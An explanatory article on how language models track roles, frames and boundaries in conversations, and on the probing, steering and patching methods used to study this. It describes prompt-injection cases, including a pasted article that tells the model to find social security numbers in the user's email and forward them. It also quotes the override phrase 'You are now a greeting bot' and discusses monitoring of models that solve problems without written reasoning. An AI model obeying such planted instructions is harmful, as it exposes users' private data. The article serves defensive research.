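# How language models represent roles, frames and boundaries in a conversation

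## What the model reads, and what counts as a role, a frame and a boundary

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A person using one sees a conversation with separate turns, but the model receives one continuous text containing the operator's instructions, the person's questions, the model's own earlier replies, and any web page or file that a tool has fetched. To respond well, the model has to work out where each part of the text came from and how to interpret it. For example, an order may only be a quotation, a threat may be part of a story, and a safety test may look exactly like ordinary use. Researchers study how models make these distinctions by measuring and altering the numbers a model computes while it processes a conversation.

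### From a list of messages to one sequence

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a label for the speaker. A *chat template*, a fixed format that comes with the model, turns the list into one sequence of *tokens*. Each token is a word, a piece of a word, or a special marker, and has its own number in the model's vocabulary. *Role tags* are the special tokens that mark where one speaker's text begins and ends. Each message's content has an opening tag before it and usually a closing tag after it.

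| Order | Role | Content | Produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Instructions to help with a shared folder, and a description of a file-listing tool | The company that runs the service |
| 2 | user | A question about which of two drafts is older | The person typing |
| 3 | reasoning | A note that the answer depends on the files' dates | The model |
| 4 | assistant | A call to the file-listing tool | The model |
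| 5 | tool | Two file names with their dates | The file-listing program |
| 6 | assistant | The answer, that the March draft is older | The model |

Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One format puts markers around the user's messages and no opening marker before the assistant's, while the other starts every message with a marker for the speaker. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. The guide also explains that, for many models, the software adds the assistant's opening marker at the end of the sequence, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying, because it only continues the sequence it is given.

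OpenAI (2025) published a complete template for its gpt-oss models, called harmony. Token 200006 opens a message, a header gives the role, token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. Harmony has a "developer" role for what most formats call the system prompt, and it puts reasoning under the assistant role with an extra label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, instead count five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Developer messages belong with the system role in this count. The five-role count is more useful for studying a model's internals, since developers want a model to rely on its reasoning in ways that it should not rely on other text.

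This scheme developed without an overall plan. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that in 2020 a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people typed the labels "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts to get an answer. ChatGPT turned the labels into tags in 2022. Software now inserts the tags, and if someone types one into a chat window, the provider's software can break it up into ordinary tokens. Developers added tool and reasoning tags later, each to meet an engineering need.

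A tag shows which role the software assigned to a piece of text, not necessarily where the text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that developers can send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. The model has no other record to check them against. It may also be unable to see text it did generate, because the harmony guide tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only where a tool call interrupted it.

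### What happens to a token inside the model

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, usually dozens. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step does further computation at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what is already there. For the token at position *t* in layer *l*:

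x(t, l+1) = x(t, l) + attention(t, l) + feedforward(t, l)

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *Activations* are all the numbers a model computes during a run, including the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The word "delete" starts from the same vector in a system message and in a web page, because the usual design doesn't label each token with its role. Any information about role has to come through attention, from the tags or other clues in the preceding text.

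A token also cannot attend to anything that comes after it. Suppose a user writes a paragraph of commands and then adds that it was a speech from a play. The vectors at the commands contain no information about that remark, and only tokens from the remark onward can combine it with the commands. So a model may represent a passage one way while processing it and use it differently later, which matters when choosing which token to measure at.

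### Role, persona, frame and boundary

A *role* is the source that the conversation's format assigns to a piece of text. Ye and colleagues define a token's role by the tags that enclose it, so each content token has exactly one role, which anyone with the full sequence can look up.

A *persona* is the character that a model is playing. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat, and the model replies in pirate dialect. The system message changes only the persona, so the whole reply still has the role "assistant".

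A *frame* is how a reader should take a stretch of text: as sincere, quoted, fictional, role-played or part of a test. Frames can nest, as when a character in a novel reads a letter aloud, whereas the messages in a chat template form a flat sequence. Standard templates have no tag for a frame, so a reader has to infer it.

A *boundary* separates one role or frame from another. Tags mark role boundaries. A quotation mark or a phrase such as "once upon a time" may mark a frame boundary, but some frame boundaries are unmarked. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives an example of an unmarked one. A user pastes in an article on productivity, without quotation marks, and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. The whole message has the user role. OpenAI wants the model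 to infer where the pasted text begins, treat it as quoted, and ask the user about the odd request before acting on it.

### Where the idea of a frame comes from

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave the term "frame" its modern sense in the 1955 essay "A Theory of Play and Fantasy". At a zoo in San Francisco, Bateson had watched two young monkeys make moves that resembled combat but were not, and concluded that they must also be exchanging the message "this is play". That message changes what their other signals mean. A playful nip stands for a bite, but not for the attack that a bite would stand for. Bateson compared this kind of frame to a picture frame, which signals that viewers should not interpret the picture the way they interpret the wallpaper. The essay also describes interactions built around the question "is this play?", where the participants cannot be sure of the answer. A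 model that may or may not be undergoing a test is in roughly the same position.

In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished two ways of transforming an ordinary activity. In a *keying*, such as a rehearsal or a staged fight, everyone involved understands that the activity is not the real thing. In a *fabrication*, some participants deliberately mislead others about what is going on. A fire drill is a keying if it is announced and a fabrication if it isn't. AI evaluations also come in both kinds, and a model has to work out the frame from circumstantial clues only when the evaluation is unannounced.

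In the later essay "Footing" (1979), Goffman divided the speaker's role into three parts. The *animator* produces the sounds or marks, the *author* chooses the words, and the *principal* is the party whose position the words express. A press secretary who reads out a colleague's draft is the animator, the colleague is the author, and the government is the principal. A role tag records something close to the animator, the channel through which the words arrived. In the pasted article, the line about social security numbers carries the "user" tag because the user delivered it, even though a stranger wrote it and only the stranger wants it carried out.

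In *Mental Spaces* (1985), the linguist Gilles Fauconnier explained how one sentence can hold several frames at once. In his account, expressions such as "Ann believes", "in the painting" or "if" prompt a listener to set up a separate space where different facts may hold. Connectors link a thing in one space to its counterpart in another, and a speaker can use the name of one to refer to the other. "In Len's painting, the girl with blue eyes has green eyes" is therefore not a contradiction, because the blue eyes identify the real girl and the green eyes belong to her painted counterpart. A web note, also titled *Mental Spaces*, applies this vocabulary to language models. It notes that a model may use one stored value either to report what a character believes or to decide what happens in the story world, so an experimenter has to specify which of the two they are measuring.

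### "Delete the file" in five settings

The same three words can call for quite different responses.

| Where the words stand | Role | Frame | What a competent reader tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types them as a request | user | sincere | Which file the user means, and whether the user has the right to delete it |
| A web page that a tool has fetched contains them | tool | a third party's words | That the page's author has no standing to give orders |
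| A user asks for them in French | user | quoted | That the task is to produce a French sentence |
| A character in a story speaks them | user or assistant | fictional | Which file exists in the story, and who hears the order there |
| An evaluator types them to see what the model does | user | test | That the file may be a dummy and the request a check on conduct |

A model needs to use some judgement even when a request is sincere. The 2025 *Model Spec* lists deleting files among the side effects a model should minimize, and says the model should ask for clarification when a mistake would be hard to undo.

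The line in the web page has no authority by default, but the user can give the page some by asking the model to follow the steps on it. Similarly, a programmer who asks for a new feature expects a coding assistant to follow the project's README file. The right response to the line may therefore change even when its role and wording stay the same.

A model asked to translate a quoted instruction to delete something does not have to decide whether to carry out the deletion, even when the quotation has no marks around it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses cases where the system message sets a text-processing task, such as wrapping the user's message in XML tags, and the user's message contains a different instruction. The correct response processes that instruction as text.

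An order given in a story affects the characters in it. This gets more complicated when the model plays one of them. If the model is playing a ship's computer and also has a working file tool, it should normally respond to the captain's "delete the file" with a line of narration, not a tool call. The model has to track whether "the file" means the one on the ship or its counterpart on the user's disk.

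The test item is the hardest to distinguish from the sincere request, because its words, role and tags can all match. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's current rule that a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being an evaluation. A model could clearly represent "this is a test" and still follow that rule.

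The user role can cover four of the five settings, so role tags alone cannot separate them.

### Why roles carry authority

Early chat models had tags but no firm policy on whose instructions should take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. The model should ignore a "misaligned" instruction, such as a demand to sell a car for one dollar, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

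To train this behaviour, the team at OpenAI split ordinary requests into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. They also taught it to answer as if it had never received misaligned instructions. In one example, the system message tells the model to list the main verbs in the user's text. The text contains "You are now a greeting bot" and an instruction to output a greeting, and the correct answer is "are, output". Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests.

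Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the policy as a procedure, with the developer role now between system and user. Start with the set B of all possible responses. Go down the ranks, and let C(i) be the set of responses that the role at rank *i* would accept:

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

Suppose the system message forbids deleting anything, and the user asks the model to delete the file and reply in French. No response can satisfy both the system message and all of the user's requests, so the formula, taken literally, discards all of those requests, including the one for French. Guo and colleagues give a more sensible explanation alongside the formula, which is that a model should ignore only the instructions that conflict.

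OpenAI's *Model Spec* extends the ranking beyond roles. In the 2025 version, quoted text in any message has no authority by default, and neither do assistant messages or tool outputs. A model therefore has to track the frame as well as the role to work out what it should obey. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

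All of this describes what models should do. Whether they represent these distinctions internally and whether they act on them are separate questions, and outputs alone often can't answer either. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that obeys a line in a web page may have represented the line as the user's words (*role confusion*), or may have represented the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Researchers therefore ask whether a distinction is *readable*, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier) can recover it from the activations, and whether it is *used*, meaning that changing how the model represents it changes what the model does.

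*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested conflicting system and user instructions and found that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually follows the user, although its residual stream encodes in each case which instruction it will follow. Adding a suitable vector to the activations raised the rate of genuine compliance with the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. This causal result covers one model and four kinds of conflict, all over formatting, wording or style.

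## Reading and changing internal representations: probes, steering and patching

The result on Llama-3.1-8B came from both reading the residual stream and intervening on it. Many researchers stop after the reading and still conclude that the model "represents" the property. That word can cover claims of very different strength.

### What it takes to represent a property

The weakest claim about a property is that it can be read from a model's activations, and this requires a probe that works on texts it was not trained on. A model computes its activations from the text, so nearly anything about the text may leave a trace in them, including its length, its language and whether it contains a semicolon. A successful probe shows that such a trace exists, but not that any later layer uses it.

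A model uses a property if changing its representation of that property changes its behaviour in roughly the way that changing the property itself would. For example, if an experimenter alters the activations for a tool's output to resemble those for user text, a model that uses this representation should become more likely to follow instructions in the output. Garbled replies alone would not be evidence that the model uses it.

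A stronger claim is that the representation keeps its meaning across contexts. A direction that separates user text from tool text in English customer-service chats should also separate them in French, or in a long coding session. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a well-known failure of this kind. Researchers trained classifiers on affirmative sentences to tell true statements from false ones, and others then found that the classifiers did not generalize to negated sentences. The classifiers had detected something real, but it wasn't truth in general. In role-play, the meaning of a direction can even reverse.

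Friedman and Duede also list four conditions other philosophers have set for a belief-like representation: it should be mostly accurate, cohere with related representations, work across domains, and guide behaviour. The last two apply directly to roles and frames. The accuracy condition doesn't, because in role confusion the model's representation of a source is wrong but may still guide its behaviour.

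### Directions, probes and steering

Most of this research relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode features as linear subspaces of their activations, which need not line up with individual neurons (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*). In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, and activations further along it have more of the feature.

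Even if the hypothesis is right, an experimenter has to pick a property that the model tracks. Friedman and Duede recall work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where labelling the board by colour gave very different results from labelling it relative to the player whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for "user text" may only roughly approximate some other distinction, such as "text to obey", that coincides with user text in most conversations.

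Let h be one token's residual-stream vector at one layer. A *logistic probe* for user text against tool text computes a probability:

P(user | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w · h multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimize the following loss, where y is 1 for user text and 0 for tool text:

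loss = −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

A simpler method skips this optimization. It takes the mean state μ for each class and draws the direction from one mean to the other:

v = (μ_user − μ_tool) / |μ_user − μ_tool|

Dividing by the length gives v a length of 1. The *projection* of a state onto the direction is then p = v · h, and a natural threshold is the projection of the point midway between the means. Logistic probes and difference of means can give quite different directions. A logistic probe may rely on a tiny but very consistent difference that the rest of the network doesn't use, while the *difference-of-means* direction includes everything that differs on average between the classes, whether relevant or not.

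Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The projection rises by exactly α, or falls if α is negative. The experimenter chooses the layer, the tokens and the strength α.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real residual-stream vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two user texts have the states (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two tool texts have the states (0, 2) and (2, 0). The user mean is (4, 5) and the tool mean is (1, 1). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The user mean projects onto v at 6.4 and the tool mean at 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9.

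A new text has the state (2, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, which is below 3.9, so the classifier assigns it to the tool. A logistic probe with w = v and b = −3.9 would give it a 0.25 probability of being user text.

Steering with α = 2 moves the state to (3.2, 3.6). The projection is now 4.8, past the midpoint, and the probability is 0.71. The classifier's output had to change because steering moved the state along the direction the classifier measures, so the change doesn't show whether the model uses that direction. To test that, an experimenter runs the remaining layers on the altered state and checks whether the model now treats the tool's text more like a user's request.

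### How a probe can learn style instead of role

Now suppose that the first entry of each vector depends on the role tag and the second depends on writing style. In the training texts, users wrote conversationally and tools returned terse output, so tag and style always changed together. The direction (0.6, 0.8) therefore mixes the two and gives more weight to style. Texts that break the pattern expose this:

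| Tag | Style | Typical state | Projection | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user | conversational | (4, 5) | 6.4 | user |
| tool | terse | (1, 1) | 1.4 | tool |
| tool | conversational | (1, 5) | 4.6 | user (wrong) |
| user | terse | (4, 1) | 3.2 | tool (wrong) |

When style and tag disagree, the classifier classifies by style. Training on equal numbers of all four kinds of text gives the means (4, 3) and (1, 3) instead. The difference is then (3, 0), the direction is (1, 0), and the classifier gets all four rows right.

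The mixture also makes steering results hard to interpret. Each unit of α along (0.6, 0.8) shifts the tag entry by 0.6 and the style entry by 0.8, so if the model's behaviour changes, the experimenter can't tell which shift caused it.

A good score can hide the problem. Researchers usually report an *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

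AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

AUROC needs no threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be reversed. The four original training texts have projections of 6.6 and 6.2 for the user and 1.6 and 1.2 for the tool. If we add a terse user text (3.2) and a conversational tool text (4.6), the user text scores higher in eight of the nine possible user-tool pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.89, even though the classifier gets both added texts wrong.

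Detectors with similar overall scores can be responding to different properties. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran five methods on the same prompts, some of which contained *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker has planted in text the model is processing. On one Qwen model, two of the methods had almost the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794. The first, a linear probe on the final prompt token, was much better at detecting attacks that failed (0.898) than attacks that worked (0.637). The second, which measured how far attention shifts away from the trusted instruction, was better at detecting attacks that worked (0.949) than attacks that failed (0.691). The probe seems to respond to the presence of suspicious text, and the attention measure to something closer to the model following it.

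### Controls for probes

The most direct control is to put identical text under different tags. If the same sentence appears once as a user message and once as tool output, any difference in the activations at its words must come from its context, which includes more than the tags. For example, tool output tends to come later in a conversation than the first user message, so a careful design also matches the position and the preceding text. This control is important for role probes, which predict a token's role from its activations, because writing style might shift the model's own representation of role, and only a probe that did not learn style in training can detect that.

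Reversing the link between role and format is a harsher test. If users wrote prose and tools returned JSON, a structured data format, in the training data, then users paste JSON and tools return prose in the test data. A probe that detects role should keep its AUROC, while the AUROC of one that detects format will fall below 0.5. In the two-dimensional example, the AUROC is 0 on a test set containing only the mismatched texts.

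A linear probe on vectors with 4,000 entries can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,001 examples, however meaningless, so a high score on its own training data is weak evidence that it has found a real pattern. As a further check, the experimenter shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and tests it on new texts. The AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information has leaked from the training set into the test set, for instance through near-duplicates that share a label. A stricter version gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same in training and testing. A probe that does well on this task has enough capacity to memorize words, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the model represents the property being tested.

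Experimenters often combine several datasets and split them at random into training and test sets, so every dataset appears in both. A probe can then score well by learning to recognize which dataset an example came from. Testing on a dataset that was left out of training removes this shortcut, and Gupta and Tembey cite work in which activation probes did substantially worse under that test. They also cite a case where length, position or surface appearance could explain a probe's high score at detecting injections.

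None of these controls can show that the model uses the property.

### Patching, and controls for interventions

Patching replaces activations with ones from another run of the model. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, an experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling where landmarks are.

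For roles, run A might contain a sentence in a user message and run B the same sentence in a tool's output. *Full-state patching* replaces the whole vector for a token, and *direction patching* replaces only the component along v:

full state: h_B′ = h_A

along a direction: h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

With the user state (5, 4) as the source and the tool state (2, 2) as the target, a full patch gives (5, 4). The states' projections onto v are 6.2 and 2.8, so a direction patch adds 3.4v to the tool state and gives (4.04, 4.72). The new state has the user state's projection onto v and keeps the tool state's component at right angles to v.

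A full patch transfers everything the state contains, including features unrelated to role. It can also succeed trivially. Replacing the whole vector at the final position after the last layer always reproduces run A's prediction, because the model computes the prediction from that vector. Patches at earlier layers and positions are more informative.

Interventions need their own controls. A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so experimenters compare the effect of v with that of random vectors of the same length. Completely random vectors are a fairly weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they will be nearly at right angles to most of the directions the model uses. A fairer comparison uses a direction taken from real activations, such as the difference between the mean activations of two arbitrary groups of texts.

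A null result is also ambiguous. If adding the "user text" direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not use that direction, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or too small an α. A *positive control* helps to separate these explanations by applying the same procedure, at the same layer and a comparable strength, to a property already known to respond, such as the language of the reply. If that has no effect either, the null result is little evidence that the model doesn't use the "user text" direction.

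### When a patch creates the effect it seems to find

Makelov and colleagues found that direction patching, which looks more precise than full-state patching, can produce an effect through a pathway the model wasn't using.

A state with two entries is again enough to show how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose the state is (2, 0) in run A and (0, 0) in run B, and the output equals the second entry. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry *causally disconnected*, because it differs between the runs but no later layer reads it. They call the second *dormant*, because it controls the output but is the same in both runs. A full patch turns B into (2, 0), and the output stays at 0. Patching along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 instead replaces B's projection of 0 with A's projection of √2, so B becomes (1, 1) and the output rises to 1. The patch has used the difference in the disconnected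 entry to change the dormant one. An experimenter who saw only this patch would wrongly conclude that v holds the information the model uses to tell A from B.

Makelov and colleagues found a real instance in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model relies partly on the position of the repeated name. The team used an optimization method to search for a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They searched first in the hidden activations of a feed-forward step, before its output weights are applied, and then in the residual stream.

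| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the feed-forward activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
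| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Changing only the feed-forward direction nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, although replacing the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthened it. The feed-forward step's output weights multiply part of the direction by zero, so that part cannot affect the rest of the network. Removing it eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the corresponding test, and the team accepted it as a genuine success after further checks. However, this optimized direction flipped more predictions than the whole vector did, so I am wary of using the size of its effect to measure how much the model normally relies on it.

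The team found that the risk is greatest when the search for a direction overfits a small dataset. It considers patching the residual stream safer than patching inside a feed-forward step.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can only find properties that someone has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

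f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Each feature's direction is a column of W_d. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a label such as "quoted speech" is a hypothesis that needs the same controls as a probe.

Features can also serve as steering directions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering negatively on a single refusal feature from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, raised accuracy to 93%. They described the work as preliminary, but it is fairly direct evidence that the model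 used the feature in this task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and announced in the report's title that it was giving them lower priority (the report is listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team describes a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems directly.

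### Turning activations into words

Newer tools produce words instead of scores. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the concepts that a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how a small change to a vector in a middle layer would affect the model's later computation. Averaging these tables over many token positions gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction, and the lens lists the words whose directions are most active. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that a word's direction can be active even if the model never writes that word.

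The team also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads, in experiments described in 量子位's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, a Chinese news report on the paper. When the researchers asked Claude how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" appeared in the lens partway through, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced the France direction with China's. All four answers changed to those for China, which suggests that the direction keeps its meaning across at least those four tasks.

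The lens reads single words, which limits its use for studying roles and frames because a concept such as "an instruction quoted inside a web page" may not correspond to any one word. It is also noisy because derivatives from some token positions corrupt the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

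*Natural language autoencoders* produce full descriptions of activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description can express a relation between several things, which a list of words can't. In the study, the descriptions became more informative during training.

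However, the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so a description could help rebuild the activation and still make a false claim about the model. The team therefore checked its case studies with independent methods when it used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. These descriptions need at least as much checking as probe scores, because a fluent sentence about what a model is "thinking" is easier to believe.

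Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading its output. Lindsey says this makes *white-box monitoring*, which inspects the model's activations, more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to be a main safeguard, but they can catch problems that monitoring the written output misses.

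## Who is speaking: how tags and writing style shape the role a model represents

Tags give every token in a conversation a correct role, so researchers can check a model's internal representation of roles against a known answer. Ye and colleagues did this in their work on role confusion (ICML 2026) and found that the role a model represents depends much more on a passage's writing style than on its tag. They argue that this is why models obey commands planted in web pages, a form of prompt injection. The finding about style is well supported for the models they tested. The explanation of prompt injection is harder to establish because it requires evidence that models use the represented role when they respond to a command.

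### How the role probes work

Writing style and tags go together in ordinary conversations, so Ye and colleagues trained their probes on identical text under different tags. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of pretraining text and wrapped each passage separately in the model's own system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. This gave them 1,250 sequences per model, or about 1.28 million tokens. For example, an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class might appear once under each tag.

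Many chat templates put reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the final answer always follows a block of reasoning, and a probe could learn to detect this later position instead of the role. The team therefore put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block and matching filler before the other roles' tags so that positions lined up.

They then trained a probe at each layer on the activations of the content tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. The probe extends the logistic probe to five classes:

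P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here r is one of the five roles, and each role has its own weights w and offset b. The sum in the denominator runs over all five roles, so their probabilities add up to 1. The team calls the probability of the user role *Userness*, and defines *Systemness*, *Assistantness* and *Toolness* likewise. *CoTness* is the probability of the reasoning role, and is named after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning. The scores below are averages over tokens at a middle layer.

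Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it passed two checks. It had to classify new neutral text correctly and also work on real, correctly tagged conversations, although it had never seen a conversation in training. They report that all the models they tried separated user text from assistant text well, but that fewer separated reasoning cleanly. The open OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b was especially good at separating all the roles, and most of the detailed evidence comes from it.

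### One conversation under three sets of tags

The clearest demonstration uses a short chat in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then where to plant them in Austin, Texas. The chat contains the user's questions and the model's reasoning and answers. The team ran the same words through the model with the correct tags, with no role tags, and with one pair of user tags around the whole conversation.

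| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | User tags around everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, CoTness averaged only 3% on the user's questions and 5% on the answers, so the probe did not give everything a high score. It had learned only from differences produced by tags, yet removing the tags hardly changed its output. The reasoning scored only 2% on Userness when it was in user tags.

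Ye and colleagues conclude that being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning both activate a single feature meaning "this is my reasoning", and that the model has no separate features for the two. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the two are the same up to overlapping linear projections. The experiment supports only the cautious version, because tags and style both move activations along the direction that the probe measures but may also have separate effects in the thousands of other dimensions.

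It is also unclear what the shared direction represents. A language model predicts what comes next, and both a reasoning tag and a paragraph that sounds like reasoning make more reasoning likely. A feature that represents the kind of text to expect, rather than who is speaking, could produce all the results in the table. Training the probe on neutral text can't rule this out. It prevents the probe from learning style as a shortcut, but barely penalizes it for responding to styles that rarely occur in web text.

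The result under user tags is ambiguous for another reason. A whole conversation inside one user message looks like a pasted transcript. In Goffman's terms, the user is then the animator of the reasoning and the model is still its author. A model that represented the passage as "my reasoning, pasted in by a user" would be right, but a probe with five mutually exclusive classes has no class for that. High CoTness is therefore a mistake only if the model goes on to rely on the pasted reasoning as it would on its own.

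### The same test on four models

The team repeated the comparison on 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's usual style. They then compared the correct tags with tool tags around the entire conversation. The tool-tag version resembles an agent reading user-like text on a web page.

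| Model | Userness of user text, correct tags | Userness of user text, tool tags | Toolness of user text, tool tags | Assistantness of replies, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

Style clearly affects the role scores more than the tags do in all four models. If the tags determined the role, Userness and Assistantness would fall to about 0% under tool tags and Toolness would rise to about 100%. The team also traced the scores through the layers and found no depth at which the tags had the stronger effect.

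Changing the tag lowered Userness and raised Toolness in every model, so the paper's statement that the model ignores the tag in the tomato conversation is too strong as a general description. Percentages close to 100 also hide large changes in the odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds in favour of "user" fell from about 332:1 to about 7:1, whereas in gpt-oss-120b they fell only from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1. These odds are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that models differ a lot in how much the tag affects them. The numbers better fit the paper's description of its layer-by-layer results, in which tags act as weak offsets to a dominant style signal.

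Other experiments confirm that tags have some effect when the words stay the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 models represent a message distinctively when it carries the assistant tag. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave models byte-identical false statements, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role tags, and found that the tag affected how readily the models pointed out the error.

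*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between tracking roles by *content* (the style and meaning of each message) and by *structure* (the tokens around it). Tracking by content works just as well without tags, as the tomato conversation illustrates. Tracking by structure is reliable only if the model attends to the genuine special tokens. It may instead rely on a cruder rule, such as looking for the nearest word that resembles a role label, which could lead it to the wrong role.

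### System text and position

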